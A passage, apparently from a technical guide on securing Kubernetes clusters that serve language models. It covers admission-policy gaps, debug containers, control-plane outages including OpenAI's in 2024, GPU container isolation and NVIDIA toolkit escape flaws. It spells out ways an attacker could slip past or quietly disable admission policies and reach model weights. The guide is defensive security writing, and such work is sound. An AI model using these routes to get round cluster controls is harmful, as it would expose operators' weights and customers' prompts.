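| The same server, rewritten to follow the rules | Admitted | Admitted |
| The thief's pod, with its image pinned by digest | Admitted | Rejected |
| A debug container with an unpinned image, added to the running server | Admitted | Rejected |

The policy checks only pods, so it admits the tutorial's Deployment. When a Kubernetes controller then requests the pod, the API server rejects it because it breaks every rule except the one on privileged containers. The engineer's command appears to succeed, but no server starts, and the reason is in the ReplicaSet's event list. A second policy that checks Deployments could report the problem immediately. Because the controller, rather than the engineer, requests the pod, exempting system controllers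 from the policy would also exempt everyone who can create a Deployment.

The thief's pod follows all five rules because it specifies a digest, though for the thief's own image, and the thief only needs to read the weights. The fix is to require image names to start with the company's registry name and the slash after it, so that `registry.example.com.attacker.net` does not match.

This rejects the pod as the thief wrote it, but a pod's specification can replace the image's start command, so the thief could name the company's own vLLM image, which includes Python, and use it to copy the weights. Health checks and start-up hooks can also run commands. A tighter design removes the pipeline's permission to create pods. RBAC lets the pipeline update only one named Deployment, and a policy compares the old and new versions and rejects any change except to the image's digest. Kubernetes controllers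 then create the pods.

### Debug containers

Engineers can debug a running pod by adding a temporary container, which Kubernetes calls an ephemeral container. It shares the pod's network address and can mount the same volumes, so one added to the vLLM server's pod can read the weights. Requests to add one go to a separate part of the API, the `pods/ephemeralcontainers` subresource.

A rule on `pods` does not cover it. In Kubernetes' matching rules, even `*` excludes subresources. Comments in a copy of the Kubernetes source code hosted by NetApp define `pods` as the pods themselves and `pods/*` as all their subresources.

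The policy above is misleading because it lists ephemeral containers, but the API server does not evaluate it when someone adds one. The sample policy against privileged containers in Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* has the same mismatch. Under that policy, an engineer with permission to debug pods could add a privileged ephemeral container to a running pod. The API server would then reject edits to the pod, such as a new label, while the privileged container kept running.

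Adding `pods/ephemeralcontainers` to the policy's list of resources corrects this. The API server passes the whole pod for that request, so the same expressions work. Using `pods/*` instead would also match `pods/binding`, where the scheduler creates a small object to assign a pod to a node. That object has no list of containers, so the expressions would fail with an error, and under `Fail` no new pod in the namespace could be assigned to a node.

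Pod Security Admission checks ephemeral containers, so it rejects a privileged one in a namespace that enforces the `baseline` level. It still admits an ordinary debug container from any registry.

### What admission does not cover

Admission rules can match requests to create, update, delete or connect, but not reads. Only RBAC therefore limits who can read pod logs through the API, and the logs contain customers' prompts if the model server logs them. Opening a shell in a container counts as connecting, so a policy can forbid it, but the policy cannot check what the user types once the session is allowed.

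A new policy also does not stop pods that are already running. Because the example policy matches updates, the API server would reject ordinary edits to an older pod that breaks the rules, but the pod would keep running until someone replaced it. An administrator who raises a namespace's Pod Security Standards level gets warnings about existing pods that violate the new level, but CEL policies have no such check.

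Admission rules cannot stop static pods, which the kubelet starts from files on its node. Kubernetes (2018) warned that the rules also cannot stop pods that someone writes directly into etcd. Nor do the rules cover what a program does after it starts, and some model servers can load a different model without a request to the Kubernetes API.

As of version 1.37, the API server by default no longer sends admission webhooks the requests that other programs use to check a token or a user's permissions. Kubernetes made this change because a faulty webhook could block these checks and lock everyone out. Companies that use a webhook to monitor these requests will stop receiving them after the upgrade, so Kubernetes advises operators to check their webhook rules beforehand. Operators can turn the change off for now.

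### The bootstrap gap and the self-protection gap

Webhook configurations, CEL policies and their bindings are API objects, so they do not apply until someone creates them and the API server loads them. The Kubernetes project calls the period before then the bootstrap gap. It matters most when a company builds a new cluster, restores one from a backup or recovers from an etcd failure. An attacker's pod admitted during the gap stays after the rules take effect.

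The self-protection gap lasts for the life of the cluster. The API server does not apply webhooks or CEL policies to changes in webhook configurations, policies and bindings, because a faulty rule could otherwise block its own repair. Admission therefore cannot stop a user with permission to delete policies from deleting all of them, and RBAC has no deny rules that could protect particular objects. The Kubernetes developers considered adding deny rules, but decided that this would require a major redesign and would not close the bootstrap gap.

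An attacker can disable an admission policy without deleting it. Changing its binding from `Deny` to `Audit` leaves the binding in place but stops it from blocking requests. Some policies also take settings, such as a list of allowed registries, from a separate parameter object. If the binding treats a missing parameter as a pass, deleting that object turns off the rule. If the binding does not name a namespace, the API server may look for the parameter in the namespace of the request, where the requester may have write access.

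### Policies in files

Manifest-based admission control moves the rules out of the API. Kubernetes introduced it as alpha in v1.36, off by default, and Kubernetes moved it to beta in v1.37. The design makes the feature available by default at the beta stage, but nothing changes until an administrator provides files. It works as follows:

1. The administrator writes webhook configurations or CEL policies as files on the machine that runs the API server. Their names must end in `.static.k8s.io`, and the API server refuses to create API objects with that ending.
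2. The API server's own configuration names a directory for each type of rule: validating webhooks, mutating webhooks, validating policies and mutating policies.
3. The API server loads all the files before it reports itself ready. If one is invalid, it does not start.
4. While running, it watches the directories and replaces the rules when the files change. If a new file is invalid, it keeps the old rules and logs the error.
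5. For each request, it evaluates rules from files before rules from the API.

The rules in files cannot refer to API objects. A policy cannot take parameters, a binding can name only a policy from the same set of files, and a webhook needs a full URL instead of a Service name. These limits make the rules less flexible, but the rules keep working when etcd is down, and nobody can disable them by deleting a parameter object.

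Rules loaded from files do not appear in the API, so an engineer cannot look up the rule there when the API server rejects a pod. An administrator can identify decisions based on these rules in the audit log because the rules' names have a reserved suffix.

Large clusters usually run several API servers, and each reads its own policy files. If one of three servers lacks a policy, about a third of requests skip it, so an attacker can get past the policy by retrying. Each API server publishes a hash of the rules it has loaded, so an administrator can compare the hashes to find the server that differs.

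### The published protection example

Because rules in files have no circular dependency, the API server can apply them to changes in other admission rules. The Kubernetes announcement of the feature includes a policy that rejects updates and deletions of admission objects labeled `platform.example.com/protected: "true"`. The policy checks the label on the old version of the object, so an attacker cannot remove the label first and then delete the object.

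The policy lists validating policies, their bindings, and both types of webhook configuration, but not mutating policies or their bindings. If a company relies on a mutating policy to add the runtime class to every pod, someone can delete that policy despite the label. The example in the feature's documentation covers all six types.

Both versions protect only labelled objects, so an attacker could delete a policy that someone forgot to label. They also do not stop an attacker from creating new objects. Adding a validating policy cannot loosen the existing ones, because a request has to pass all of them, but a new mutating webhook could receive copies of secrets as the API server stores them, or edit pods in ways that no validating rule checks. A new validating webhook that never responds could block changes across the cluster.

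The examples also leave out things that the protected rules depend on:

- the program behind a webhook, which an attacker can stop so that a rule set to `Ignore` no longer applies;
- parameter objects and namespace labels, including the labels that set Pod Security levels;
- the rules of engines like Kyverno and Gatekeeper, which store them in object types of their own.

An administrator can add all of these to the policy in the file. Exceptions for particular users are weaker because a cluster administrator can usually impersonate the exempt account.

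### Who has to be trusted

According to the announcement, baseline policies "can't be removed by a cluster admin, accidentally or otherwise". This holds for changes made through the API. On a self-managed cluster, an administrator can often reach the policy files another way, such as through a pod that mounts a directory of the control-plane machine. The published policy against privileged containers would not stop this, because it exempts the `kube-system` namespace and does not check for mounts of this kind. A change to the files takes effect within about a minute, without a restart.

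To keep out a hostile cluster administrator, the rules in the files would have to block such pods in every namespace, with narrow exceptions for system programs that need them. The administrator would also have to lose the `nodes/proxy` permission, which allows commands to run in control plane pods, and all access to etcd. Without these steps, the files protect against mistakes and stolen accounts with narrower rights, but not against a hostile cluster administrator.

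With these steps in place, the company has to trust the tools that copy files to the control-plane machines, such as Ansible or Puppet, and the people with root access to those machines. Anyone who can change the repository that those tools read can change the policies. Some companies run the API servers as pods in a separate management cluster, where the files may come from an API object. The administrators of that cluster then control the policies.

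On a managed service, the provider runs the control plane. The blogger younsl (2025) notes that customers of Amazon's EKS, Google's GKE and Microsoft's AKS do not control the control plane's feature gates, the switches for features still in development. The feature is on by default in beta, so customers may not need to set its gate, but they still cannot place files on the API server's machine or point its configuration at them unless the provider offers a way.

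If a provider offered this, the protection could be stronger than on a self-run cluster, because the customer's own administrators should not be able to reach the files. According to Datadog Security Labs, even a customer with cluster-admin rights should not be able to reach the control plane's network. The provider's staff could still change the rules, and customers could not list them through the API.

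Customers without access to the files have to rely on RBAC to limit who can change admission objects, and on audit-log alerts when someone does. They can also store the policies in a repository and have a program restore any that disappear. A pod admitted while a policy is missing keeps running after the program restores it. The program's own account also needs permission to change policies, so an attacker who steals its token could change them too.

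## What happens when the control plane fails

Permissions, admission policies and the audit log all need a working API server, so a company that relies on them also depends on the control plane staying available. An outage does not itself expose the model weights, but it stops engineers from changing anything through the API, even to respond to a break-in.

### What continues and what stops

Model servers that are already running keep answering requests. The kubelet has the specification of each pod on its node, and the node normally holds its own copy of the rules that forward a Service's traffic.

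| Event during the outage | Result |
| --- | --- |
| vLLM crashes | The kubelet restarts its container on the same node |
| A node fails | No controller replaces its pods, and the Service may keep sending them traffic |
| Demand rises | The number of replicas stays the same |
| An engineer changes a permission or policy | The change fails |
| A pod's address changes | Other programs do not learn the new address |

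Two companies that rent out GPUs had outages of this kind in 2026. In March, a fault in Crusoe's managed Kubernetes service lasted just over three hours, according to Pingoru's *Crusoe incident* (2026). Customers had trouble getting cluster credentials or creating clusters, but existing workloads kept running. In August, a network fault at CoreWeave disrupted Kubernetes API requests in one zone for about an hour. In a status message copied in IsDown's *Network Connectivity Issue* (2026), the company reported no impact on running workloads at that point.

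A control plane outage does more harm the longer it lasts. If one of four model servers is on a node that fails during the outage, about a quarter of new connections may go to a dead address until the control plane returns. An engineer who finds an intruder in a pod cannot delete the pod or revoke its service account's permissions. The intruder cannot use the API either, but can still read the weights and prompts inside the pod.

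### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI ran hundreds of Kubernetes clusters when a single change took down the control plane in most of the large ones. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a new telemetry service that collected measurements from the control plane. The service's configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request took more resources to handle in larger clusters.

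If the work per request is proportional to the number of nodes, the total load grows with the square of that number, so a cluster 50 times the size of a test cluster gets 2,500 times the load. OpenAI had tested the service in a staging cluster the day before without seeing a problem. It had also checked how much processor time and memory the service would use in every cluster, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

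The failure spread to the model servers through the Domain Name System (DNS), which OpenAI's services used to look up each other's network addresses by name. OpenAI's DNS depended on the API server. Each node cached recent answers, so services kept working at first. As those answers expired over about 20 minutes, services lost contact with each other. With the caches empty, more queries went to the DNS servers, which added to the load on the control plane.

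The delay also hid the fault while the rollout continued:

| Time (PST) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:23 pm | An engineer's change merges and the deployment pipeline starts |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The pipeline applies the change to all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts fire |
| 3:16 pm | Customers begin to see errors, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:40 pm | The impact on customers peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
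| 7:38 pm | All clusters have recovered |

The engineers identified the cause almost as soon as customers noticed a problem, but recovering the first cluster took another 80 minutes because they had to remove the telemetry service through the same API servers that it had overloaded. They shrank clusters to reduce the load, blocked network access to the Kubernetes administration APIs and added capacity to the API servers until they could delete the service. Some clusters then stayed degraded because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time. ChatGPT, the API and the video service Sora were degraded or unavailable during the outage, which lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes.

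OpenAI had seen a similar failure 16 days earlier. According to *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024), a change to namespace labels caused the networking software to recompute its records. Small clusters handled this, but it overwhelmed the control planes of three of the largest GPU clusters. The unresponsive control planes again slowed the repair, because engineers had to move workloads out by hand. OpenAI responded by locking namespace changes and freezing some infrastructure deployments, but these measures did not stop the telemetry rollout.

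According to an analysis on the engineering blog ahmet.im, the telemetry service was only the trigger, and the root cause was DNS's dependence on the control plane. OpenAI names both in its own account. Limiting API requests would have reduced the overload, but independent DNS would have let services keep reaching each other whatever caused the overload.

### Remedies and later outages

OpenAI announced five remedies:

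- rolling out infrastructure changes in phases, while monitoring the control plane as well as the services;
- testing what happens when the control plane is missing or a bad change goes out;
- emergency access to the API servers, which OpenAI did not yet have;
- removing the dependence of running services on the control plane;
- faster recovery, with better caching, adjustable rate limits and regular drills in replacing a whole cluster.

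OpenAI did not report another API-server overload in its accounts of several later outages, but some of those outages involved related weaknesses. In June 2025, an automatic operating-system update cut many GPU nodes off the network, and ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35%. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because OpenAI had no emergency tool to restore the nodes' connections. Such a tool would have provided a different kind of access from the one OpenAI had promised six months earlier.

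The following month, engineers deployed faulty code to a control-plane cluster meant mainly for low-priority work. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) explains that the cluster also managed some production model servers. Among other measures, OpenAI promised a circuit breaker to halt automated changes before they do widespread damage.

In March 2026, a circuit breaker contributed to an outage that lasted about 30 minutes. It had paused some scheduling operations, but other systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. OpenAI (2026) found that when the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took many model servers out of service.

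A control plane can also cause an outage while working as configured. The search company Lucidworks (2026) lost all its hosted language models in one region for 95 minutes during a routine Kubernetes upgrade. The upgrade process counted a node as cleared once its pods had left, even if their replacements had not started, and so removed every copy. Downloading the images for the new pods then took 30 to 52 minutes instead of the usual two to four.

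### Limiting the load on the API server

For years, the API server's main protection was a cap on requests in progress, with separate limits for reads and writes. A busy monitoring program could use up the limit and block the controllers that keep the cluster working. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness Alpha* (2020) warned that a few broken nodes or controllers could turn a local problem into a control-plane outage.

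API Priority and Fairness, stable since v1.29, divides the API server's capacity among priority levels. Rules called FlowSchemas assign each request to a level based on its caller and type. Requests that take more work to process use more of a level's share, and requests that exceed the share wait in a queue or receive an error. By default, Kubernetes puts its built-in controllers in a high level and the service accounts of most other pods in a low one. If the telemetry service had used an ordinary service account, its requests would probably have gone into the low level, leaving capacity for controllers and engineers. OpenAI has not said whether it used the feature.

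The defaults do not limit memory well. A list request can make the API server load every object of one type, and Kubernetes' *KEP-3157*, a design proposal, warns that a few such requests can seriously disrupt a large cluster. An intruder whose stolen token can list objects across the cluster could therefore overload it on purpose. *Kubernetes API Priority and Fairness*, a 2026 Southern California Linux Expo talk, recommends limits on expensive list requests and on non-critical programs that run on every node. The API server's detailed logs show which priority level a program's requests fall into.

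### Recovery without a second overload

An API server that restarts after an overload can overload the control plane again. It normally answers many requests from its watch cache, an in-memory copy of the data in etcd. The cache is empty after a restart and can take more than a minute to fill in large clusters.

Kubernetes programs typically open a watch, a long-lived request that delivers changes as they happen. In older versions, watches had to wait while the API server's cache was filling, and each waiting watch used up part of its priority level's share of request capacity. A few tens of them could block a whole level, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-4568* (2024). Some list requests went straight to etcd instead of waiting. Listing the pods on one node, which takes little work with a full cache, then required reading the data for all pods and discarding most of it.

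The newer design delays and rejects requests:

1. At startup, the API server does not report itself ready until the caches for the built-in object types are full or a time limit passes.
2. If a cache is still empty or has to be rebuilt, the API server rejects watches that need it with HTTP error 429, "too many requests".
3. It passes requests for single objects to etcd, because their cost is limited.
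4. It passes a list request to etcd only if the request sets a maximum number of results and does not filter them. It rejects other list requests that need the cache.

The rejections became stable in v1.34. The startup delay has been on by default since v1.36 and permanent since v1.37. This helps when engineers add API servers during an outage, as OpenAI did, because each new server starts with an empty cache. It would probably not have prevented the original overload, which came from new requests rather than a restart.

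The startup delay does not cover custom object types, such as those that KServe and KubeRay use. Programs also have to wait before retrying after a 429 error, because immediate retries can keep the API server busy rejecting requests.

### Rollouts that outlast the caches

The telemetry change reached all of OpenAI's clusters within an hour of merging. A post on ahmet.im instead recommends deploying to several staging environments, then to production clusters in batches, one region at a time, with 30 to 60 minutes between batches. Given OpenAI's 20-minute DNS delay, a shorter wait could have let a second batch start before the first failed.

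Cluster size matters as much as the wait between rollout stages, because neither of OpenAI's 2024 overloads affected small clusters. A staged rollout that leaves the large clusters until last won't expose this kind of fault until it reaches them. Including one large cluster early would expose it sooner, provided the company can move that cluster's traffic elsewhere.

Automation can also undo a repair. In July 2026, OpenAI engineers rolled back a faulty configuration, but a bug in the deployment system let an automated deployment reapply it, causing a second disruption of about 34 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

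### Service discovery that outlasts the control plane

CoreDNS, the usual DNS server in Kubernetes clusters, copies the addresses of Services from the API server into its own memory. According to ahmet.im, it keeps giving out the last addresses it received if it loses that connection, so OpenAI may have used a custom DNS server. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) offers another explanation, that a hidden DNS dependency may have made the outage worse. Mauskop, an engineer at the hosting company Render, argues that a few lines of configuration would have reduced the outage's severity if OpenAI's setup was like Render's.

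An in-memory copy of the addresses isn't enough for DNS to survive an outage, because a CoreDNS pod loses that copy if it restarts while the API server is down. DNS pods that share machines with an overloaded API server may also run short of processor time. Running several CoreDNS pods on separate machines reduces both risks.

Old addresses in DNS are mostly harmless while nothing in the cluster changes. A partial failure is more dangerous because the cluster can keep changing. If Kubernetes can still replace pods but the program that updates DNS has stopped, a rollout can move every model server to a new address while DNS still lists the old ones. The new servers pass their health checks but receive no traffic. If another tenant's pod now has one of the old addresses, customers' prompts could go to that pod. Certificates that prove a server's identity prevent this if the gateway checks them.

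### Emergency access

An engineer who needs to remove a faulty program from an overloaded cluster can use a priority level called `exempt`, whose requests the API server handles immediately. Requests from members of `system:masters` are exempt by default, but a stolen credential for that group gives full control of the cluster. An administrator can instead create an emergency account that can only delete certain workloads, and write a FlowSchema that assigns the account's requests to `exempt`.

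If the API server has run out of memory or cannot accept connections, engineers cannot manage the cluster through it and need another route, such as a separate login to the nodes. The kubelet's own interface is not a reliable substitute, because the kubelet normally checks callers' permissions with the API server. If engineers stop a faulty container through the container runtime, the kubelet starts it again unless they stop the kubelet first.

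A superuser login to a GPU node exposes the weights and prompts on it, so companies can keep the credentials offline, require two people to release them, and raise an alert in a separate system whenever someone uses them. Companies also need to check that the login system does not run in the cluster or depend on its DNS.

### A policy webhook that blocks replacements

Suppose the company with weights in `models` uses a webhook to verify image signatures, and has set it to fail closed, so that an error blocks the request. The webhook runs as a single pod, on the same node as one of the company's four model servers. Then the node fails:

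1. The control plane marks both pods for deletion, and controllers request replacements.
2. The API server calls the webhook to check the new model server, gets no answer and rejects the pod.
3. The controller tries again, with longer and longer waits, and gets the same result.
4. If the webhook's rules also cover its own namespace, the API server rejects its replacement too, and the cluster cannot recover until an engineer steps in.

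The other three model servers keep answering requests, but total capacity is down by a quarter, and the company cannot replace any more servers it loses. If the webhook failed open, the replacement would start at once, but so would any pod the thief created with the stolen pipeline token.

An overloaded API server can cause the same problem even when no node has failed. Some webhooks send their own requests to the API server while checking an object. If those requests wait in the same queue as the request under review, the webhook may time out, and the API server rejects the object. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* recommends giving the webhook's requests a higher priority or exempting them from concurrency limits.

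Engineers under pressure may delete the webhook's configuration to get the model server running again. This removes the check for everyone, and an attacker who can crash the webhook could do so and wait for engineers to delete it. The company can reduce the risk by running several copies of the webhook on different nodes, limiting it to the namespaces that need it, and moving rules that need no outside information into CEL policies. If engineers do remove the webhook, they need to check every pod created while it was gone.

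## What separates pods on a GPU machine

The Linux kernel separates ordinary containers running on the same node. The API server plays no part in keeping pods apart once they are running. On a GPU machine, the separation also depends on NVIDIA's driver and several helper programs. An intruder who has taken over one customer's model server needs a flaw or misconfiguration in one of these to reach another customer's server on that machine.

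### Containers and the kernel they share

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes that the kernel restricts, mainly through four features.

Linux namespaces, which are unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces, limit what a process can see. A container has its own view of the file system and usually its own list of processes, and each pod normally has its own network addresses and ports.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time and system memory a container can use and which device files it can open. They do not limit GPU memory, which NVIDIA's driver allocates. A model server can therefore use all the memory on a shared GPU while staying within every limit in its pod specification.

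Capabilities split the superuser's powers into about 40 separate rights, such as loading a kernel module. Container runtimes leave a container's root user with only a few of them.

Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. Container runtimes come with a default filter that blocks dozens of rarely needed calls, but Kubernetes applies it only if the pod specification enables it or an administrator has made it the kubelet's default. The `restricted` Pod Security level requires a filter.

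A single kernel enforces all four restrictions for every container on the node, so a kernel flaw that a container can reach through permitted calls may defeat them all at once. One such flaw, Copy Fail, became public in 2026. A mistake in the kernel's encryption interface let an unprivileged process alter the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of files read from disk, even for files it had no right to change. E2B, which sells sandboxes based on virtual machines, points out that the whole host shares this cache and that the file on disk stays intact, so inspecting the disk later would not reveal the change.

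E2B has a commercial reason to stress the danger of shared kernels, but the mechanism matters for model serving because containers that start from the same image on one node normally share cached copies of its files. If two customers' servers on a node used the same vLLM image, an intruder in one could have used Copy Fail to alter code that the other runs. A flaw with a similar effect followed in October. According to AlmaLinux's *ZDI-CAN-33367* (2026), it let an unprivileged user change files they had permission only to read, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, scored its severity 7.8 out of 10.

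Mirantis' *Running AI Workloads in Hardware-Isolated Sandboxes with k0s and Kata Containers* warns that a compromised model server can reach every other tenant on the same kernel. It can do so only by exploiting a flaw, which may be unknown or already patched on that node.

### What user namespaces change after an escape

By default, a program that runs as root in a container also has root's user ID on the host. The other restrictions limit what it can do, but if a flaw gives it access to the node's files, it can read and change them as root.

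User namespaces, a type of Linux namespace, break this link. If a pod sets `hostUsers: false`, the kubelet assigns it its own range of 65,536 user IDs on the host. Root inside the container might then be user 131072 on the host, an account with no special rights. The Kubernetes project made the feature stable in v1.36 and promises that a process that escapes has "no administrative power over the underlying node".

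The promise holds for an escape into the node's file system. If an intruder got out of the vLLM container this way, the kernel would refuse access to the kubelet's credential, which belongs to root, and to other pods' files, which belong to other user IDs. The intruder could still read any file that every user may read.

The user ID mapping fails if a kernel flaw lets an intruder write to kernel memory, because they can then change their user ID or switch off the checks. It does not prevent exploits of flaws like Copy Fail, which need no special rights. It also does not protect anything inside the compromised pod.

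Kubernetes turns on user namespaces only for pods that set `hostUsers: false`. The company that protects its `models` namespace with a CEL policy can add the rule `!object.spec.?hostUsers.orValue(true)`, which rejects any pod without that setting. The file system behind each of the pod's volumes must also support ID-mapped mounts, so a company that keeps its weights on network storage should test this first.

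### How a container gets a GPU

The vLLM example asks for a GPU with one line in its pod specification, `nvidia.com/gpu: 1`. Several programs act on it:

1. A device plugin, a helper pod on each GPU node, gives the kubelet a list of the node's GPUs. The kubelet reports the number to the API server.
2. The scheduler picks a node with a free GPU.
3. The kubelet on that node chooses a GPU and asks the device plugin how to make it available. The plugin returns the settings that the container needs.
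4. The container runtime calls the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software on the host that prepares containers to use GPUs.
5. The toolkit adds the GPU's device files to the container, along with NVIDIA's libraries from the host. An image cannot simply bring its own copies, because the libraries have to match the version of the driver in the host's kernel. Part of this work happens in hooks, programs that the container runtime starts while it is creating the container.
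6. vLLM opens the device files and sends commands to the driver.

Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) is a newer way to do the first three steps. A pod refers to a claim that describes the hardware it needs, such as a GPU with a minimum amount of memory, and the scheduler chooses a specific device. In v1.36, support for partitioning a device reached beta and was on by default. The same release made DRA's administrator access stable, which lets a monitoring tool use GPUs that other pods already hold. Kubernetes allows such claims only in namespaces with a particular label, so anyone who can label namespaces can enable this access.

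Neither method changes the last three steps much. The pod doesn't need a privileged setting, and a GPU request passes the `restricted` level, because the toolkit adds the device files after admission.

The toolkit can also expose GPUs that the scheduler did not assign to a pod. In its older mode, it reads the list of GPUs from an environment variable, which a container image can set. On a node where every container goes through the toolkit, a pod that requested no GPU may therefore see all of them. NVIDIA provides a setting that makes the toolkit ignore the variable in unprivileged containers, and operators of shared nodes need to turn it on or use a newer mode.

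An ordinary web service needs none of this software on its node:

| Component | Where it runs | What a tenant can feed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device plugin or DRA driver | A helper pod with access to the kubelet's socket | Little beyond the request for a device |
| Container Toolkit hooks | On the host, while the container starts | The image's files and settings |
| NVIDIA driver | Inside the host's kernel | Every GPU command the container sends |

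The driver is most exposed to an intruder because it handles commands for as long as the model server runs. A seccomp filter can block a type of driver command by its number, but it cannot inspect the data structure passed with it. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* describes the driver's interface as hundreds of undocumented C functions that process input from untrusted containers inside the kernel. NVIDIA has published part of its kernel code, but the firmware and the path by which programs submit work to the GPU remain proprietary, so outsiders cannot fully audit them. Edera sells container isolation, and its post shows how much code is exposed without establishing how many exploitable flaws that code contains.

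### NVIDIAScape

In May 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz showed at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin that a container image could take over its host through a toolkit hook. They won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook ran as a privileged process on the host but inherited environment variables from the container image, so whoever built the image could make the hook run their own code as root on the host. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) gives the same cause, a lack of restrictions on environment variables before the hook starts.

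The attacker has to get a vulnerable GPU node to start an image they control, but the host does not have to be reachable from the internet. A supplier who rents GPU time and brings a container image can do this, but one who uploads only a model cannot, even if the model includes code, because the platform runs it in its own image. The thief with the stolen pipeline token could also have done it, unless an admission policy limited images to the company's registry. From the host, the attacker could read the weights and prompts of every other customer on the machine.

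GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), which carries NVIDIA's own version data, lists the toolkit as affected up to 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator, which installs it, up to 25.3.0. The toolkit's newer CDI mode was vulnerable only in versions before 1.17.5. Wiz gives 25.3.1 as the last affected GPU Operator, but AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists 25.3.1 as the fixed version, together with toolkit 1.17.8. Administrators who cannot upgrade can switch off the hook, which exists for compatibility with certain versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs.

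TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* repeats Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. The estimate presumably comes from Wiz's scans of its customers' cloud accounts for vulnerable software. If so, it measures how many organisations had a vulnerable version of the toolkit installed, and Wiz's customers may not be typical. Far fewer organisations would have been running strangers' images. The day after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

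NVIDIAScape was one of several escapes through the same software:

| Flaw | Cause | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2024-0132 | The toolkit checks something that an attacker can change before it is used | Takeover of the host |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The same kind of race | A crafted image gains access to the host's files |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | A hook inherits variables from the image | Root on the host |
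| CVE-2026-24260 | Another race between check and use | Code execution and extra privileges |

Wiz also found the first of these. The second worked against the toolkit's default configuration, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359*. The newest appeared on 1 July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) scores it 8.5 and lists GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected. An attacker needs few privileges, but the attack is hard to carry out. Toolkit 1.19.1 fixes it, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround for those who cannot update.

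The toolkit has to work on the host with files and settings that an image's author wrote. Each of these flaws arose from handling such input, and more are likely. A platform that accepts customers' images cannot rely on updates alone, because each flaw was exploitable before anyone published a fix. Wiz recommends putting at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between tenants.

### Sandboxed runtimes

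The policy for the `models` namespace requires a runtime class called `sandboxed-gpu`. This doesn't guarantee that pods run in a sandbox, because anyone who can delete and recreate the runtime class can point it at the ordinary runtime.

gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that answers most of the container's system calls itself, and it makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker with an exploit for a Linux system call usually reaches gVisor's code instead of the flawed code in Linux.

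gVisor makes an exception for GPU commands, which it checks against a list of permitted ones and forwards to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. The list reduces what an intruder can reach, but a flaw in a permitted command still exposes every container on the machine. If the node uses the Container Toolkit to prepare the sandbox, the toolkit's hooks still run on the host.

Kata Containers runs each pod in its own small virtual machine, with its own Linux kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates these machines using hardware support in the processor. To give a pod a GPU, the host assigns the whole device to the pod's virtual machine, which is called passthrough. The NVIDIA driver and the toolkit then run inside the virtual machine, and the host's hardware stops the GPU from reading memory outside it. An exploit like NVIDIAScape would give the attacker root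 in a virtual machine that contains only their own pod.

Google's hosted Kubernetes offers both approaches, and Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* compares them:

| | gVisor | Small virtual machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel the container uses | gVisor's, with a subset of Linux's system calls | A full Linux kernel of its own |
| Start time | Under 200 milliseconds | About one to two seconds |
| Extra resources | Vary with use, with a low memory base | A quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory per pod |
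| Node requirement | Container-Optimized OS, Google's own system | Nested virtualization |

These fixed overheads are small for a model server. The extra memory is about 1% of the size of Mistral-7B's weights, and two seconds matter little when loading takes minutes. But the figures describe pods in general and do not include inference speed. With passthrough, the driver communicates directly with the GPU, so text generation should be only slightly slower. Reading weights through a virtual disk may be slower, and gVisor adds work to every command it forwards. A company choosing between them would need to measure loading time and tokens per second with its own model.

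Availability is often the harder problem. Many sandbox services use Firecracker, Amazon's hypervisor for small virtual machines. According to Northflank, which sells a competing service based on Kata, Firecracker-based products cannot sandbox GPU workloads because they lack GPU passthrough. Northflank also says that most rented virtual machines do not support nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another. Without it, a company can rent whole physical servers or fall back on gVisor.

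In November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced a way to avoid nesting virtual machines. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes pods that each run in their own virtual machine, with their own kernel, beside the rented machine and under the same hypervisor. AWS claims near-native processor and memory performance and charges nothing extra. A company would need to confirm that the sandboxes accept GPUs before moving model servers into them. It could already use them for other untrusted code, such as a customer's data-processing scripts.

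### PwnEscape and the limits of virtual machines

A virtual machine puts most, but not all, of the host's kernel out of a tenant's reach. For example, network packets from a Kata pod normally pass through the host kernel's networking code, whether or not the pod has a GPU.

PwnEscape, or CVE-2026-99999, was a flaw in that code. A virtual machine can have the host calculate a packet's checksum and specify where in the packet to write it. The host's kernel used this position without comparing it with the packet's header, so a malicious packet could make the kernel overwrite a header it had already checked. The kernel then processed the packet using the wrong size. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) traces the flaw to changes made in 2008 and 2010, so it had been in Linux for up to 18 years.

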